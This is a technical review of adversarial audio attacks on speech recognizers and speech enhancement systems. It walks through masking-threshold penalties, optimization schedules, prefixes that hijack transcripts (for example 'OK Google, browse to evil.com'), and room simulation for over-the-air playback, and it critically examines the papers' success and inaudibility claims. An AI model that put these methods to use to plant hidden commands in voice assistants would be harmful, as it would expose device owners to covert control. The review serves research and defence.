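Schönherr and colleagues conclude from the lower φ that commands are much easier to hide in music. The WERs are harder to compare. The WER for speech reaches 138% because Kaldi tends to transcribe the carrier when an attack fails. Music without clear words gives Kaldi much less to transcribe, so a failed attack probably adds fewer errors. The lower WER for music at strict tolerances may therefore partly result from the scoring. At 30 and 40 dB, where most attacks work, speech has the lower WER in both columns.

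### What "below the hearing threshold" means here

At the settings that work well, the perturbation can exceed the thresholds of human perception, although the paper's abstract describes the attack as manipulating the signal below them. A tolerance of 20 dB lets the perturbation reach ten times the amplitude of the masking threshold, and 40 dB lets it reach a hundred times. With no tolerance (λ = 0), the attack mostly does not succeed within 1,000 rounds.

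The paper justifies the tolerance by calling the thresholds tight. Coder designers leave a safety margin, so a sound slightly over the threshold may well go unheard, but a tolerance of 20 to 40 dB is hard to defend. In the worked example of the 60 dB tone, the threshold at the tone's own frequency was 51.6 dB, so a perturbation 20 dB above that would be louder than the tone meant to hide it. Even under the cautious coding rule that keeps noise 29 dB below the signal, a tolerance of 40 dB would let the noise rise 11 dB above it.

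Most of the perturbation stays far below this ceiling. Raising λ from 20 to 40 dB adds only about 1 dB to φ for speech, and the average excess over the threshold is around 5 to 7 dB. Even at λ = 0, the average excess is 3.05 dB for speech and 2.02 dB for music after 500 rounds. Since the thresholds enter only as scaling factors, they greatly reduce how far the noise exceeds them, but no setting guarantees that it stays under them. In their conference talk, Schönherr and colleagues described the noise as "mostly" under the hearing thresholds, a more careful claim than the one in their abstract.

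### Packing the command, and the figure of 98%

The attack depends on the length of the carrier as well as its loudness. The team tested how the number of speech sounds hidden per second affected the WER, using 200 adversarial examples for each rate, all with speech carriers, λ = 20 dB and 500 rounds. The WER was lowest at about four sounds per second and rose at higher rates. Lower rates gave no significant improvement and took longer to compute. "Unlock the front door" has about 15 speech sounds, so it needs a carrier of nearly four seconds, roughly twice as long as the sentence takes to speak. Packing sounds more densely makes the attack less reliable, at least under a masking threshold, although Yuan and colleagues point out that a recognizer needs only three or four frames per sound, which suggests that a command could fit into much less time.

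This dependence on the rate helps explain why another experiment in the paper produced much better results, including the claimed success in "up to 98%" of cases. The team paired a random carrier, from 150 speech files or 72 music files, with a random target text from a list of 120. If the pair needed more than six speech sounds per second, they drew a new carrier. They ran 100 such pairs for speech and 100 for music at tolerances of 0, 20 and 40 dB. They checked the transcription every 100 rounds and stopped when Kaldi output the target text without error or after 5,000 rounds.

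The best result, 98%, came from speech with λ = 40 dB, the loosest tolerance tested. The worst came from music with λ = 0, where 91 of 100 attacks still succeeded, given a slow enough command and up to 5,000 rounds. The tables above show the attack mostly failing at λ = 0 within 1,000 rounds, but on a fixed set of clips with one target text. The paper notes that a success at λ = 0 may take 500 or 1,000 rounds, and it recommends a higher tolerance because the extra rounds often add more noise than the stricter threshold prevents.

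The 98% success rate in the abstract counts every attack that succeeded within 5,000 rounds, but the computing time given with it, under two minutes for ten seconds of audio, is for 500 rounds on an ordinary six-core processor. At that speed, 5,000 rounds would take almost 20 minutes. The paper describes the success rate as already very high within 500 rounds, so many of the attacks probably did succeed quickly.

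Even 20 minutes was fast for the time. Yuan and colleagues needed one to two hours on a graphics processor for each command. Speed also helps an attacker hide the noise, because the attacker can try many carriers and settings and keep the version that sounds least suspicious, as Schönherr and colleagues recommend.

### Comparisons with other attacks on Kaldi

Yuan and colleagues' attack is the natural comparison, as it also hides chosen commands from Kaldi's users and also reports an SNR. Schönherr and colleagues compared the averages for successful examples:

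| Attack | SNR |
|---|---|
| Bochum, no thresholds | 15.88 dB |
| Bochum, λ = 40 dB | 17.93 dB |
| Bochum, λ = 20 dB | 21.76 dB |
| Bochum, λ = 0 dB | 19.38 dB |
| *CommanderSong* | 15.32 dB |

At λ = 20 dB the perturbation has less than a quarter of the relative power it has in *CommanderSong*. The SNR is worse at λ = 0 than at λ = 20 dB, which again fits the explanation that more rounds mean more noise. The Bochum paper also claims a lead over *CommanderSong* for the version without thresholds, but this is doubtful because the SNRs that Yuan and colleagues list for their 12 commands average 15.85 dB, not 15.32 dB, and 15.85 dB is practically the same as the Bochum figure.

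The two groups also attacked different Kaldi models with different commands, and Yuan and colleagues used only songs as carriers. A comparison within the Bochum attack is fairer, and there the thresholds at λ = 20 dB improve the SNR by almost 6 dB. This figure understates the benefit if the thresholds also move the remaining noise to parts of the signal where the carrier masks it.

In 2021 members of the same group ran the attack again, as a baseline for their defence. Eisenhofer and colleagues used an unmodified Kaldi and 50 speech clips of about five seconds, with "send secret financial report" as the target text, which comes to about 4.8 speech sounds per second. They allowed up to 2,000 rounds and tried four step sizes for each clip, counting the attack as successful if any of them worked. They did the same for birdsong and music:

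| Carrier | Successes without thresholds | Successes with thresholds | SNRseg without | SNRseg with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 50 of 50 | 37 of 50 | 5.80 dB | 8.71 dB |
| Birdsong | 50 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 11.83 dB | 17.76 dB |
| Music | 45 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 23.26 dB | 28.06 dB |

With the step size of the 2018 paper, only 17 of the 50 speech attacks succeeded with thresholds. The best of four step sizes gives 74% for speech, well short of 98%. For music and birdsong, the attack with thresholds nearly always failed, although the 2018 paper recommends these carriers and reports at least 91 successes in 100 for music. The 2018 experiment allowed more rounds and used many target texts, which could account for part of the gap. The gap suggests that success on carriers other than speech depends heavily on the details of the set-up. The gains in SNRseg are also somewhat overstated, because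 they cover only the successful examples, and the clips on which the stricter attack succeeds are probably the easier ones.

### What listeners heard

The university's press release, *Secret messages for Alexa and Co* (2018), describes the hidden commands as "not audible to the human ear". It also makes the milder claim that the added sound resembles random noise that listeners barely notice or don't notice at all. The paper's two listening tests address different parts of these claims. One tested whether people could understand the command, and the other tested whether they could hear a difference in quality. Participants in both tests wore headphones in a soundproofed chamber, which makes these tasks easier.

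In the transcription test, 22 people typed out what they heard in 21 recordings, which they could replay as often as they liked. Nine recordings were originals, nine were adversarial examples (three each at tolerances of 0, 20 and 40 dB), and three contained only the perturbation. Mistakes were common because the sentences came from the Wall Street Journal corpus and none of the listeners was a native English speaker. One listener typed "consumer spending search point since" for "consumer spending surged point seven percent".

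The listeners' average WER was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the adversarial examples. A statistical test found no difference, so the perturbation did not make the speech harder to understand. Before scoring, the team corrected typing errors, misspelled names and numbers. The corrections sometimes went further. In the sample transcript in the preprint by Schönherr and colleagues, the listener had typed "XXX" for a company's name, and the corrected version contains the right name. Such corrections would lower the WER a little but should affect originals and adversarial examples alike.

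None of the listeners wrote down any of the hidden commands. The WER of their transcripts against the target texts was far above 100%, and the only matching words were short ones, such as "is" and "the", that also occurred in the carrier. The recordings of the perturbation alone were a stronger test because they had no carrier to mask it. Nobody recognized any speech in them, so the perturbation is not a faint spoken command that a listener could pick out by concentrating.

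The team did not ask listeners whether the recordings sounded odd, so the test is no evidence that listeners would fail to notice the noise. The team also used only adversarial examples that had succeeded within 500 rounds, which leaves out the difficult and probably noisier cases.

The second test was a MUSHRA test, in which people rate several versions of a sound from 0 to 100 against the original. Thirty people rated three clips each of speech, music and birdsong. For each clip, they rated an unlabeled copy of the original, adversarial examples at tolerances of 0, 20 and 40 dB, and an adversarial example made without thresholds. This last version was the anchor, which should get the lowest rating. The team discarded the ratings of three people who too often failed to pick out the original or the anchor, leaving 27 participants.

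The versions with thresholds got significantly higher ratings than the anchor at every tolerance, so the hearing model clearly reduces the audible noise, but it does not remove it. Listeners gave the hidden original about 100 points in nearly all cases and usually rated it above all the adversarial examples. Schönherr and colleagues reply that a victim would not have the original to compare with. That is a fair point about how suspicious a recording would seem, but in making it they concede that somebody who listens for the difference can hear it.

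The tolerance, λ, made surprisingly little difference to the ratings. Examples at λ = 0 scored slightly higher on average than the others, but only the difference between 0 and 40 dB was significant. All the examples again succeeded within 500 rounds, and those with a higher tolerance typically needed fewer, which gave the noise less time to build up. The choice of carrier affected the ratings more than the tolerance did. In one of the nine sets, the second birdsong clip, listeners often gave the versions made with hearing thresholds more than 80 points, close to their rating of the original.

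## Masking thresholds against end-to-end recognizers

Kaldi's neural network scores frames, so the Bochum attackers had to choose in advance which speech sound each frame should contain. Attacks on end-to-end recognizers don't require this choice. In 2019, Qin and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, and Google Brain used the masking threshold to attack Lingvo, an end-to-end recognizer from Google. Its encoder turns the spectrum of the recording into a sequence of features, and its decoder writes the text piece by piece. Before each piece, the decoder computes attention weights, which set how much each moment of the recording counts. The attacker supplies only the target text, and gradient descent determines the timing along with the sound.

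### A penalty for noise above the threshold

The attack minimizes a loss with two parts:

ℓ(x, δ, y) = ℓ_net(f(x + δ), y) + α · ℓ_θ(x, δ)

The recognition loss ℓ_net gets smaller as the output of the recognizer f approaches the target text y. The masking loss ℓ_θ measures how far the perturbation rises above the masking threshold, and α, which here is a weight and not a step size, sets how much that matters. For each frame,

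ℓ_θ = 1/(N/2 + 1) · Σₖ max(P̄_δ(k) − θ(k), 0)

where P̄_δ(k) is the perturbation's level at frequency step k and θ(k) is the threshold there. With frames of N = 2,048 samples, the sum covers 1,025 frequency steps. This is a hinge loss, which stays at zero up to a limit and then rises in a straight line. Suppose a frame had only three steps, with thresholds of 50, 30 and 10 dB, and the perturbation reached 45, 33 and 16 dB. The excesses are 0, 3 and 6 dB, so the loss is 3. Noise under the threshold costs nothing, so the perturbation can be strong wherever the carrier is strong.

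The logarithms in the decibel scale made the gradients unstable, so Qin and colleagues computed the excess in units of power instead. An excess of 3 dB over a threshold of 50 dB now adds about 100,000 units to the penalty, while the same excess over a threshold of 10 dB adds about 10. The penalty is therefore weakest where the carrier masks the least noise, and any noise that listeners still hear is probably there.

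Gradient descent on both parts at once worked poorly. Fooling the network is hard by itself, and it is difficult to push a large perturbation under the threshold while still producing the target text. Qin and colleagues therefore split the attack into two stages. In the first, α is zero and the attack resembles Carlini and Wagner's. It runs for 1,000 rounds and starts by capping the perturbation's peak at 2,000, about 6% of the largest value a 16-bit sample can hold. Every ten rounds, the attack checks whether Lingvo outputs the target text, and if so it lowers the cap by at least a fifth. The resulting perturbation is quiet and produces the target text, but people can still hear it.

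The second stage starts from this perturbation, removes the cap and runs 4,000 rounds on the full loss, with the penalty's weight α starting at 0.05. It multiplies α by 1.2 every 20 rounds if the attack succeeds, and by 0.8 every 50 rounds if the attack fails. While the attack keeps succeeding, α doubles about every 80 rounds, until the penalty is heavy enough to make the attack fail. Checking for failure less often gives gradient descent time to recover the target text before the penalty eases. The search balances attack success against audible noise for each recording, so the attacker doesn't have to decide how much noise to allow.

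The gradient scaling used against Kaldi only slows or stops the growth of noise above the masking threshold, while a hinge-loss penalty pushes the excess back down. Below the threshold, scaling is more restrictive because it slows changes as the noise nears the limit, while the hinge loss lets the noise rise freely up to it.

Both methods can leave audible noise, because gradient descent will keep noise above the threshold if it lowers the recognition loss by more than it adds to the penalty. The Bochum group used φ to measure the noise that remained above the threshold, but Qin and colleagues gave no such figure, so their listening tests are the main evidence of how well their penalty worked.

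### Full sentences and what listeners noticed

Qin and colleagues took 1,000 recordings from LibriSpeech, a corpus of people reading audiobooks that Lingvo's developers also used for training. They used the transcripts of 1,000 other recordings as target texts. Lingvo transcribed every altered recording as its target text, without errors. For example, it transcribed an altered recording about a woman's "proper duties" as a sentence beginning "old will is a fine fellow but poor and helpless". On the unaltered recordings, Lingvo got only 58.6% of the sentences completely right, with a WER of 4.47%.

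Qin and colleagues' abstract describes the targets as "arbitrary" full sentences, but each was about as long as the sentence it replaced. They considered it unrealistic to make a ten-word clip transcribe as twenty words, which is consistent with the Bochum finding that densely packed commands fail more often.

The listening tests used 100 of the 1,000 examples, chosen at random, and a second version of each made with Carlini and Wagner's attack. Eighty people were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and three were excluded for getting control questions wrong. Each person took one of three 20-question tests and could replay the recordings.

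| Test | Unaltered recording | With masking threshold | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners heard noise in a single recording | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Listeners picked the original as more natural than the altered version | – | 66% | 82% |
| Listeners judged it identical to the original | 85% | 76% | 24% |

The masking threshold clearly made the perturbations harder to hear, but it is harder to say how close they came to being inaudible. Qin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between 23% and 19%, but their sample was small and could easily have missed a real difference of that size. If the groups were equal, about 26 people took each test, and each kind of recording in the first test got perhaps 170 answers.

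In the direct comparison, listeners identified the original 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so they could often hear the difference. The 66% is below the 75% that usually marks the hearing threshold in such a test, but it is an average over 100 recordings, which can include some that nearly everybody would spot. Listeners also improved with practice, by about 3% in the second half of a test. Conditions probably favoured the attack a little, since Qin and colleagues could not control the online listeners' equipment or background noise.

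The claim of "effectively imperceptible" examples therefore holds up fairly well for listeners who hear a recording once, but less well for those who can compare it with the original. It also covers only files fed directly into Lingvo, since the versions made for simulated rooms were much easier to hear.

Qin and colleagues declined to compare their results directly with the Bochum attack because Kaldi relies partly on a hidden Markov model and Lingvo does not. They encouraged readers to listen to examples from both papers instead. Avoiding a direct comparison was sensible because neither group ran both methods on one system, so a difference in success could come from the attack method, the recognizer, its training data or the length of the target texts. The listening tests also differed, since listeners gave ratings from 0 to 100 in one and yes-or-no answers and choices in the other.

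### Whisper and the attacks that drop the hearing model

OpenAI's Whisper (2022) also has an encoder and a decoder, but it was trained on 680,000 hours of speech in many languages. It copes well with ordinary noise and unfamiliar recordings. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) showed that this does not protect it from white-box attacks. Attacks meant to cause any error and attacks meant to produce a chosen sentence both succeeded on a large majority of inputs, across all model sizes. The added noise was weak, with an SNR of 35 to 45 dB according to a summary in *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026).

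The masking penalty remains in use. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) adds it to Carlini and Wagner's attack on wav2vec 2.0, an open end-to-end recognizer, but squares and sums the excesses over the masking threshold instead of averaging them, which gives large excesses more weight. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026), a paper on making recognizers harder to attack, lists the penalty alongside Carlini and Wagner's method. But many attacks from 2025 and 2026 use no hearing model, and one would be of little use to some of them.

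One such attack places a short snippet before the speech without altering the speech itself. Whisper's decoder stops when it produces a special end marker, and in 2024 researchers made a 0.64-second snippet that triggers this marker immediately, so that Whisper returns an empty transcript. In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen (2025) tried to make the snippet quieter on two of the smallest English Whisper models. They lowered its maximum peak from 0.02 to 0.005 of full scale, or by 12 dB. The snippet still emptied 95% of transcripts on the "small" model and 80% on the "tiny" one, but a snippet made for one of these models emptied none on the other. They caution that most of their figures come from single runs on a small part of the data.

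Wong and Shen limited only the snippet's amplitude and ran no listening test. A quieter snippet is harder to notice, but if full scale plays at about 96 dB, a peak of 0.005 is still about 50 dB, far above the threshold in quiet. The speech that follows can't mask it, because backward masking is too brief.

Liu and colleagues accept that people will hear the snippet and try to make it sound ordinary. Each of their prefixes lasts about a second and works on speech that the attacker has never heard. They tested two kinds of control by feeding the audio directly to open recognizers:

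- A prefix that puts "Give me a wrong answer" in front of an otherwise mostly correct transcript worked in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the recognizer, across 13 recognizers.
- A prefix that replaces the whole transcript with "OK Google, browse to evil.com" worked in 84% to nearly 100% of cases. They tested this on only eight recognizers, all with a decoder that writes each word on the basis of the words before it.

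The second kind works because it can make such a decoder output the target text and then the end marker, after which the decoder ignores the rest of the recording. To disguise the prefixes, Liu and colleagues start from a phone notification tone or a car horn and penalize any departure from that sound, without using a masking threshold. The disguise worked only partly. Listeners rated the prefixes 2.4 to 2.9 out of 5 for naturalness, depending on the recognizer, compared with an average of 4.1 for genuine everyday sounds. They also rated the prefixes as more unusual, at 2.8 to 3.4 compared with 1.7.

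An attacker who wants to garble live speech has another problem, because the masking threshold depends on sound that the speaker has yet to make. The system in *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) predicts the coming words. It transcribes the first one to four seconds of speech, and Llama 3 8B, an open language model, continues the text by up to 15 tokens (words or parts of words). A smaller network turns the audio and the text into three seconds of noise, which the system adds to the speech that follows. Xie and colleagues limited this noise by energy alone, at an SNR of 20 dB, and ran no listening test.

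On wav2vec 2.0, the attack raised the word error rate (WER) from 2.05% to 35.63%, compared with 12.23% for a reimplementation of an earlier attack on live speech. This is the best case, with one second of listening and no delay before the noise begins. The system takes about 0.6 seconds to produce the noise, so the tests with delays of half a second and one second are more realistic. Averaged over those delays, the WER was about 18%, compared with nearly 16% for the same network without text. Without a delay, the gap was much wider, at 27.9% compared with 15.6%.

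It is also doubtful that the system benefits from predicting the speaker's words correctly. When Xie and colleagues replaced the forecast with the recognizer's own transcript of the coming words, the best-case WER fell to 23.53%. Having some text seems to help the network, even if it doesn't match what the speaker says next. The attack carried over to HuBERT, a recognizer similar to wav2vec 2.0, with a WER of up to 19%. It barely affected a small Whisper model, whose WER stayed within about 1.5 points of its normal 4%.

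Limiting a perturbation's energy also leaves noise where people can hear it. *TransferBreaker* (2026) holds the perturbation to an SNR of 27 dB, about one five-hundredth of the energy of the speech. Computed measures of quality and intelligibility were good, but the noise is an even hiss that may be faintly audible in the pauses between words. Qin and colleagues found the same fault in Carlini and Wagner's examples.

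*Selective Masking Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that mixes two spoken commands and adds a perturbation that makes the recognizer transcribe only one of them, while a listener should still hear both. Despite its name, the attack doesn't use auditory masking. Its objective combines the recognition loss with a reward for similarity to the chosen command's features and a penalty on the perturbation's overall energy. The attack succeeded in all 90 trials on each of four recognizers, with average SNRs from 28.3 to 37.2 dB. The task is easier than hiding a new sentence because the target text is already in the recording. Examples made for one recognizer also worked on Whisper 52% of the time and on Microsoft's Azure service 48%. Fang and colleagues judged audibility by SNR and by how similar the waveforms looked.

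*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) instead alters a recording's acoustic features and uses a vocoder, a neural network that generates sound from such features, to rebuild the speech. Its loss includes terms that keep the result close to the original, for example by limiting jitter over time. Removing these terms made the speech sound worse and weakened the attack, perhaps because the vocoder smooths away changes that don't resemble speech. By contrast, the masking threshold made the attack on Kaldi less reliable.

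### Attacks on systems that clean up speech

Hearing models are now also used to attack speech enhancement systems, which remove background noise from calls and may do so in hearing aids. These systems output audio, so a successful attack changes what a person hears as well as what a recognizer transcribes.

Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, tried to make four open-source speech enhancement systems output gibberish. They started from the same kind of threshold as Qin and colleagues, added masking over time, and lowered every threshold by 12 dB because listeners in the earlier studies had still heard the noise. This margin is reasonable, since the formula's threshold for noise under a 60 dB tone, worked out above, was also about 12 dB too high.

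The attack enforces the limit by clipping. After every round, it reduces any point of the perturbation's spectrum that exceeds the threshold to the threshold and keeps its phase. A variant of Qin and colleagues' penalty worked less well, at least on these systems. The attack takes about an hour per recording on a graphics processor. It reliably turned the output of three systems into gibberish, even when the original recording had almost no background noise. The fourth, FullSubNet+, was harder to attack because its gradients grew so large that the computation became unstable, but this gives weak protection against an attacker who doesn't use gradients.

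Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers then compared attacked recordings with the originals in an ABX test, in which a listener hears versions A and B and says which one a third clip, X, matches. They were right 59% of the time, which was not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Results varied a lot between people and recordings, and the test had only 12 pairs, so some listeners may well hear the noise. Still, the near-chance result from expert listeners is the best evidence among these studies that a perturbation can stay hidden in a direct comparison. The attack also had an easier goal, since any unintelligible output counted as success. When Schwarzer and colleagues tried to make the systems produce a chosen sentence, the computed measures improved but the sentence was barely audible.

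Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, did get chosen sentences out. They used the gradient scaling of the 2018 attack, which Schönherr had helped to develop, and added a cap on the perturbation's total energy. To score an attack, they had five versions of Whisper transcribe the enhanced speech and averaged the WER against the target sentence. These are the results over 100 pairs of recordings for a system that maps noisy speech directly to clean speech, all with the same energy cap:

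| Tolerance λ | WER against the target | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 20% | 10.0 dB |
| 20 dB | 20% | 12.9 dB |
| 10 dB | 49% | 12.1 dB |
| 0 dB | 137% | 7.9 dB |

As with Kaldi, the attack fails when the threshold is strict, and the strictest setting doesn't produce the least noise. At the best compromise, 20 dB, the perturbation can again rise well above the masking threshold, and its power is about a twentieth of the recording's. Background noise already in the recordings helps to cover the perturbation. Makarov and colleagues used computed measures of quality without testing listeners, so their results don't establish that the noise shaped by the hearing model is inaudible.

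A diffusion system, which builds clean speech in many small steps and adds random noise at each, was harder to attack. With λ = 20 dB and the same energy cap, the WER was 80% and the SNR 7.9 dB. The randomness explains part of this difficulty, since fixing the random numbers in advance lowered the WER from 47% to 27% in an attack without limits on the adversarial noise.

*E2E-VGuard* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same masking penalty, a hinge loss, to protect recordings against voice cloning. Cloning services often run a recognizer on uploaded speech and train on the transcript, so a perturbation that produces a wrong transcript also spoils the cloned pronunciation. A second part of the loss disguises the speaker's timbre, and the masking penalty keeps the protected recording pleasant enough to publish.

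## Playing hidden commands through a loudspeaker

In the Bochum attack on Kaldi and Qin and colleagues' attack on Lingvo, the recognizer received the altered recording sample for sample as the attacker had computed it. To attack a smart speaker, the attacker has to play the recording aloud, and the sound passes through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone before reaching the recognizer.

Recognizers still transcribe ordinary speech fairly well after it is played in a room. When Qin and colleagues passed 100 unaltered recordings through simulated rooms, Lingvo's word error rate was 15.42%, compared with 4.47% for recordings fed in directly. Their hidden commands, which had worked every time as files, never worked in the simulated rooms, and neither did Carlini and Wagner's. Recognizers can cope with variations in speech because they are trained on many speakers and recording conditions,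 but this training doesn't make a perturbation robust, because gradient descent has fitted it to one exact input.

### What playback changes

In *Metamorph*, Chen, Shangguan and colleagues (2020) examined the causes of failure one at a time. They played Carlini and Wagner's examples to phones and transcribed the recordings with DeepSpeech. The first tests used a good loudspeaker half a metre from the phones in an anechoic chamber, where the walls absorb nearly all sound. Every transcript contained wrong characters, so the devices alone could spoil the attack. Between 2,000 and 4,000 Hz, the response of an iPhone 8 varied by 6 dB and that of a Samsung S7 by 3 dB. In an office, the attack never succeeded at 8 metres.

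Loss of volume did not weaken the attack, because the recognizer normalizes the level of its input. Background noise had little effect while it stayed more than 26 dB below the attack recording. When the noise was other people talking, the share of correct characters fell quickly as this gap narrowed from 26 to 22 dB.

Playback also shifts the recording in time. If a recognizer starts a new frame every 160 samples, a microphone that begins recording at an arbitrary moment will almost never produce the frames the attacker worked with. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) therefore adds silence of random length before the recording in each round of gradient descent, so that the attack does not depend on one alignment.

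### The room as a filter

A room impulse response is what a microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single very short click. The click arrives first by the direct path, followed by separate reflections from the walls, floor and furniture, and then a dense tail that dies away. The reverberation time, T₆₀, is the time the sound takes to fall by 60 dB after the source stops. In the rooms the Bochum group used, it ranged from about 0.3 to 0.8 seconds.

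Any digital recording is a row of clicks of different sizes, one per sample, and each click sets off its own copy of the impulse response. The microphone picks up the sum of these copies. This sum is the convolution of the recording x with the impulse response h:

x_h(n) = Σₘ x(m) · h(n − m)

Suppose the direct sound arrives at full strength and one reflection arrives two samples later at half strength, so h = (1, 0, 0.5). A recording with the samples 2 and 4 then reaches the microphone as 2, 4, 1, 2. The same arithmetic applies to real impulse responses, which have thousands of values.

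A reflection strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. A reflection that travels 34 cm further than the direct sound, as it might after bouncing off a tabletop, arrives one millisecond later. If it has half the amplitude of the direct sound, the two waves line up at 1,000 Hz and give 1.5 times the original amplitude. At 500 Hz they oppose each other and leave 0.5 times, which shifts the relative level of the two frequencies by 9.5 dB from what the attacker intended. If somebody moves the microphone and halves the extra distance, the 1,000 Hz component drops to 0.5 times its original amplitude. These effects are moderate at short distances, where the direct sound dominates. Chen and colleagues found that at 8 metres the reflections were closer in strength to the direct sound, and the frequency response varied much more from place to place.

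*Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020), a paper on fooling systems that recognize who is speaking, states that the formula assumes a linear, time-invariant room, meaning that doubling the input doubles the output and the room stays the same during playback. This describes air and walls well, but a small loudspeaker at high volume distorts the sound in ways that no convolution reproduces, and a person walking past changes the room's response.

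### Optimizing for many rooms

An attacker who knew h could put the convolution in front of the recognizer and run gradient descent through both. Chen and colleagues point out that learning h would normally mean hacking the victim's device first, so that it sends back a measurement. Attackers therefore usually optimize for a range of rooms in the hope that the victim's room resembles some of them.

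The method comes from work on images. Athalye and colleagues wanted an object that would fool an image classifier from any angle, and they made a 3D-printed turtle that the classifier took for a rifle from almost every viewpoint. Their technique, expectation over transformation, minimizes the average loss over many possible distortions. For sound, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that minimizes

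E_{h∼H} [ L(f((x + δ) ∗ h), t) ]

where H is a distribution of rooms, h is an impulse response drawn from it, ∗ is convolution, f is the recognizer, t is the target text and E is the average. Nobody can compute the average over every possible room, so the attacker draws a sample. Some attacks use a new room every few rounds, and others add up the losses for hundreds of rooms in every round.

Suppose raising one sample of the recording lowers the loss by 3 in one room and raises it by 3 in another, while raising a second sample lowers the loss by 2 in the first room and 1 in the other. Summed over both rooms, the first change leaves the loss unchanged and the second lowers it by 3. Gradient descent therefore builds the perturbation from changes like the second, which help in most rooms. The perturbation loses many of the small, precise changes that made the direct attack so quiet, so it has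 to be stronger to compensate.

### Ten numbers for a room

In *Robust Over-the-Air Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2019), Schönherr, Zeiler and colleagues added this method to the Bochum attack on Kaldi. They presented a revised version, renamed *Imperio*, at ACSAC, a computer security conference, in 2020.

Their simulator represents a box-shaped room with ten numbers: its length, width and height, three coordinates each for the loudspeaker and the microphone, and the reverberation time. It draws each number at random within a set range, then computes the impulse response with the image method, which treats every reflection as sound from a mirrored copy of the loudspeaker behind the wall.

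The convolution becomes a new first layer of the network, in front of the feature extraction that the 2018 attack had already turned into layers. Its derivative is

∂x_h(n)/∂x(m) = h(n − m)

so the gradient for a played sample collects a contribution from every recorded sample that it affects, weighted by the strength of the echo. The chain rule from the earlier attack gains one more factor:

∇x = ∂L/∂F(χ) · ∂F(χ)/∂F_P(x_h) · ∂F_P(x_h)/∂x_h · ∂x_h/∂x

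The attack draws a new room every ten rounds and runs for at most 2,000 rounds, so it uses up to 200 rooms. After every ten rounds, it also checks whether Kaldi outputs the target text when the recording passes through a measured impulse response. The attack uses this response only to determine when to stop, not to compute the gradient, so the attacker uses a little information about a real room. The versions with masking scale the gradient as in 2018, with a tolerance λ of 20 dB.

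To save time, the team kept the simulated responses short, at 512 or 1,024 samples (32 or 64 milliseconds) in the first version of the paper. In a room with a reverberation time of 0.3 seconds, sound falls by only about 13 dB in 64 milliseconds, so the simulation leaves out much of the tail. Doubling the length made little difference to the results.

### What worked in the Bochum rooms

For the 2019 version, the team hid commands in 100 music clips of eight seconds each and played them in a lab of about 8 by 7 by 2.8 metres, with the loudspeaker 3 metres from the microphone. They drew the simulated rooms from either a wide or a narrow range around the lab's dimensions. The wide range allowed floors from 6 by 5 to 10 by 9 metres, and reverberation times from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, but its lowest ceiling was 3 metres, a little above the real one. These are the WERs against the target text:

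| Simulated rooms | Masking | 512 samples, simulated | 512 samples, played | 1,024 samples, simulated | 1,024 samples, played |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range | No | 66.7% | 71.1% | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| Wide range | Yes | 82.0% | 88.2% | 82.3% | 82.4% |
| Narrow range | No | 66.7% | 70.7% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| Narrow range | Yes | 76.7% | 81.0% | 79.0% | 81.0% |

The simulation predicted the WERs in real playback well, with an average difference of 3.2 points. The WERs were high, with two thirds of the words wrong on average even in the best case. Masking increased the WER in playback by about 10 to 17 points but improved the SNRseg from about 13 dB to about 16 dB.

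Very few attacks produced the exact command. The team discarded clips too loud for the range an audio file can hold, then played each remaining clip five times. The highest success rate was 3.7% with masking and 1.8% without it. Masking had the higher peak rate despite its worse average WER, which suggests that both rates depended on a few clips.

Changing the lab's reverberation, or moving the loudspeaker and microphone, gave WERs of 72.0% to 80.0% without masking and 82.5% to 89.7% with it. The examples made for the narrow range did better in the original set-up, but those made for the wide range did better in three of the four comparisons after a change. An attack fitted closely to one room may therefore lose its advantage when the room's acoustics or the equipment's position changes.

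The revised paper, *Imperio*, has better results without masking than with it. At the shortest reverberation time, 5 of 20 examples produced the exact command with each of the two shorter filters (simulated impulse responses). With masking, the numbers for the three filter lengths were 0, 0 and 2 out of 20. Samples this small leave much uncertainty, since a method that works 10% of the time would fail on all 20 examples in about one of every eight tests. Even so, the evidence for commands that are both robust and shaped by the hearing model consists of 2 successes in 60 examples.

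The team also tried a lecture room, a meeting room and an office, with reverberation times of 0.80, 0.74 and 0.64 seconds. The examples did better in larger rooms, and Ettenhofer and colleagues cite a WER of 74.0% for the office. Room size may not be the reason, because the office, the smallest room, also had the greatest distance between loudspeaker and microphone. Going by the coordinates in the paper, that distance was 3.7 metres in the office, 2.9 metres in the lecture room and 1.9 metres in the meeting room.

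Some examples still worked when an obstacle blocked the straight path from the loudspeaker to the microphone. In the lecture and meeting rooms, the team put the loudspeaker on the floor, and in the office test they put it half a metre beyond the office wall. The floor positions were 1.9 and 1.4 metres from the microphone, closer than the unblocked ones, which would have helped the attack. The tests show that the attack can work without a clear line of sight, but not how much an obstacle weakens it.

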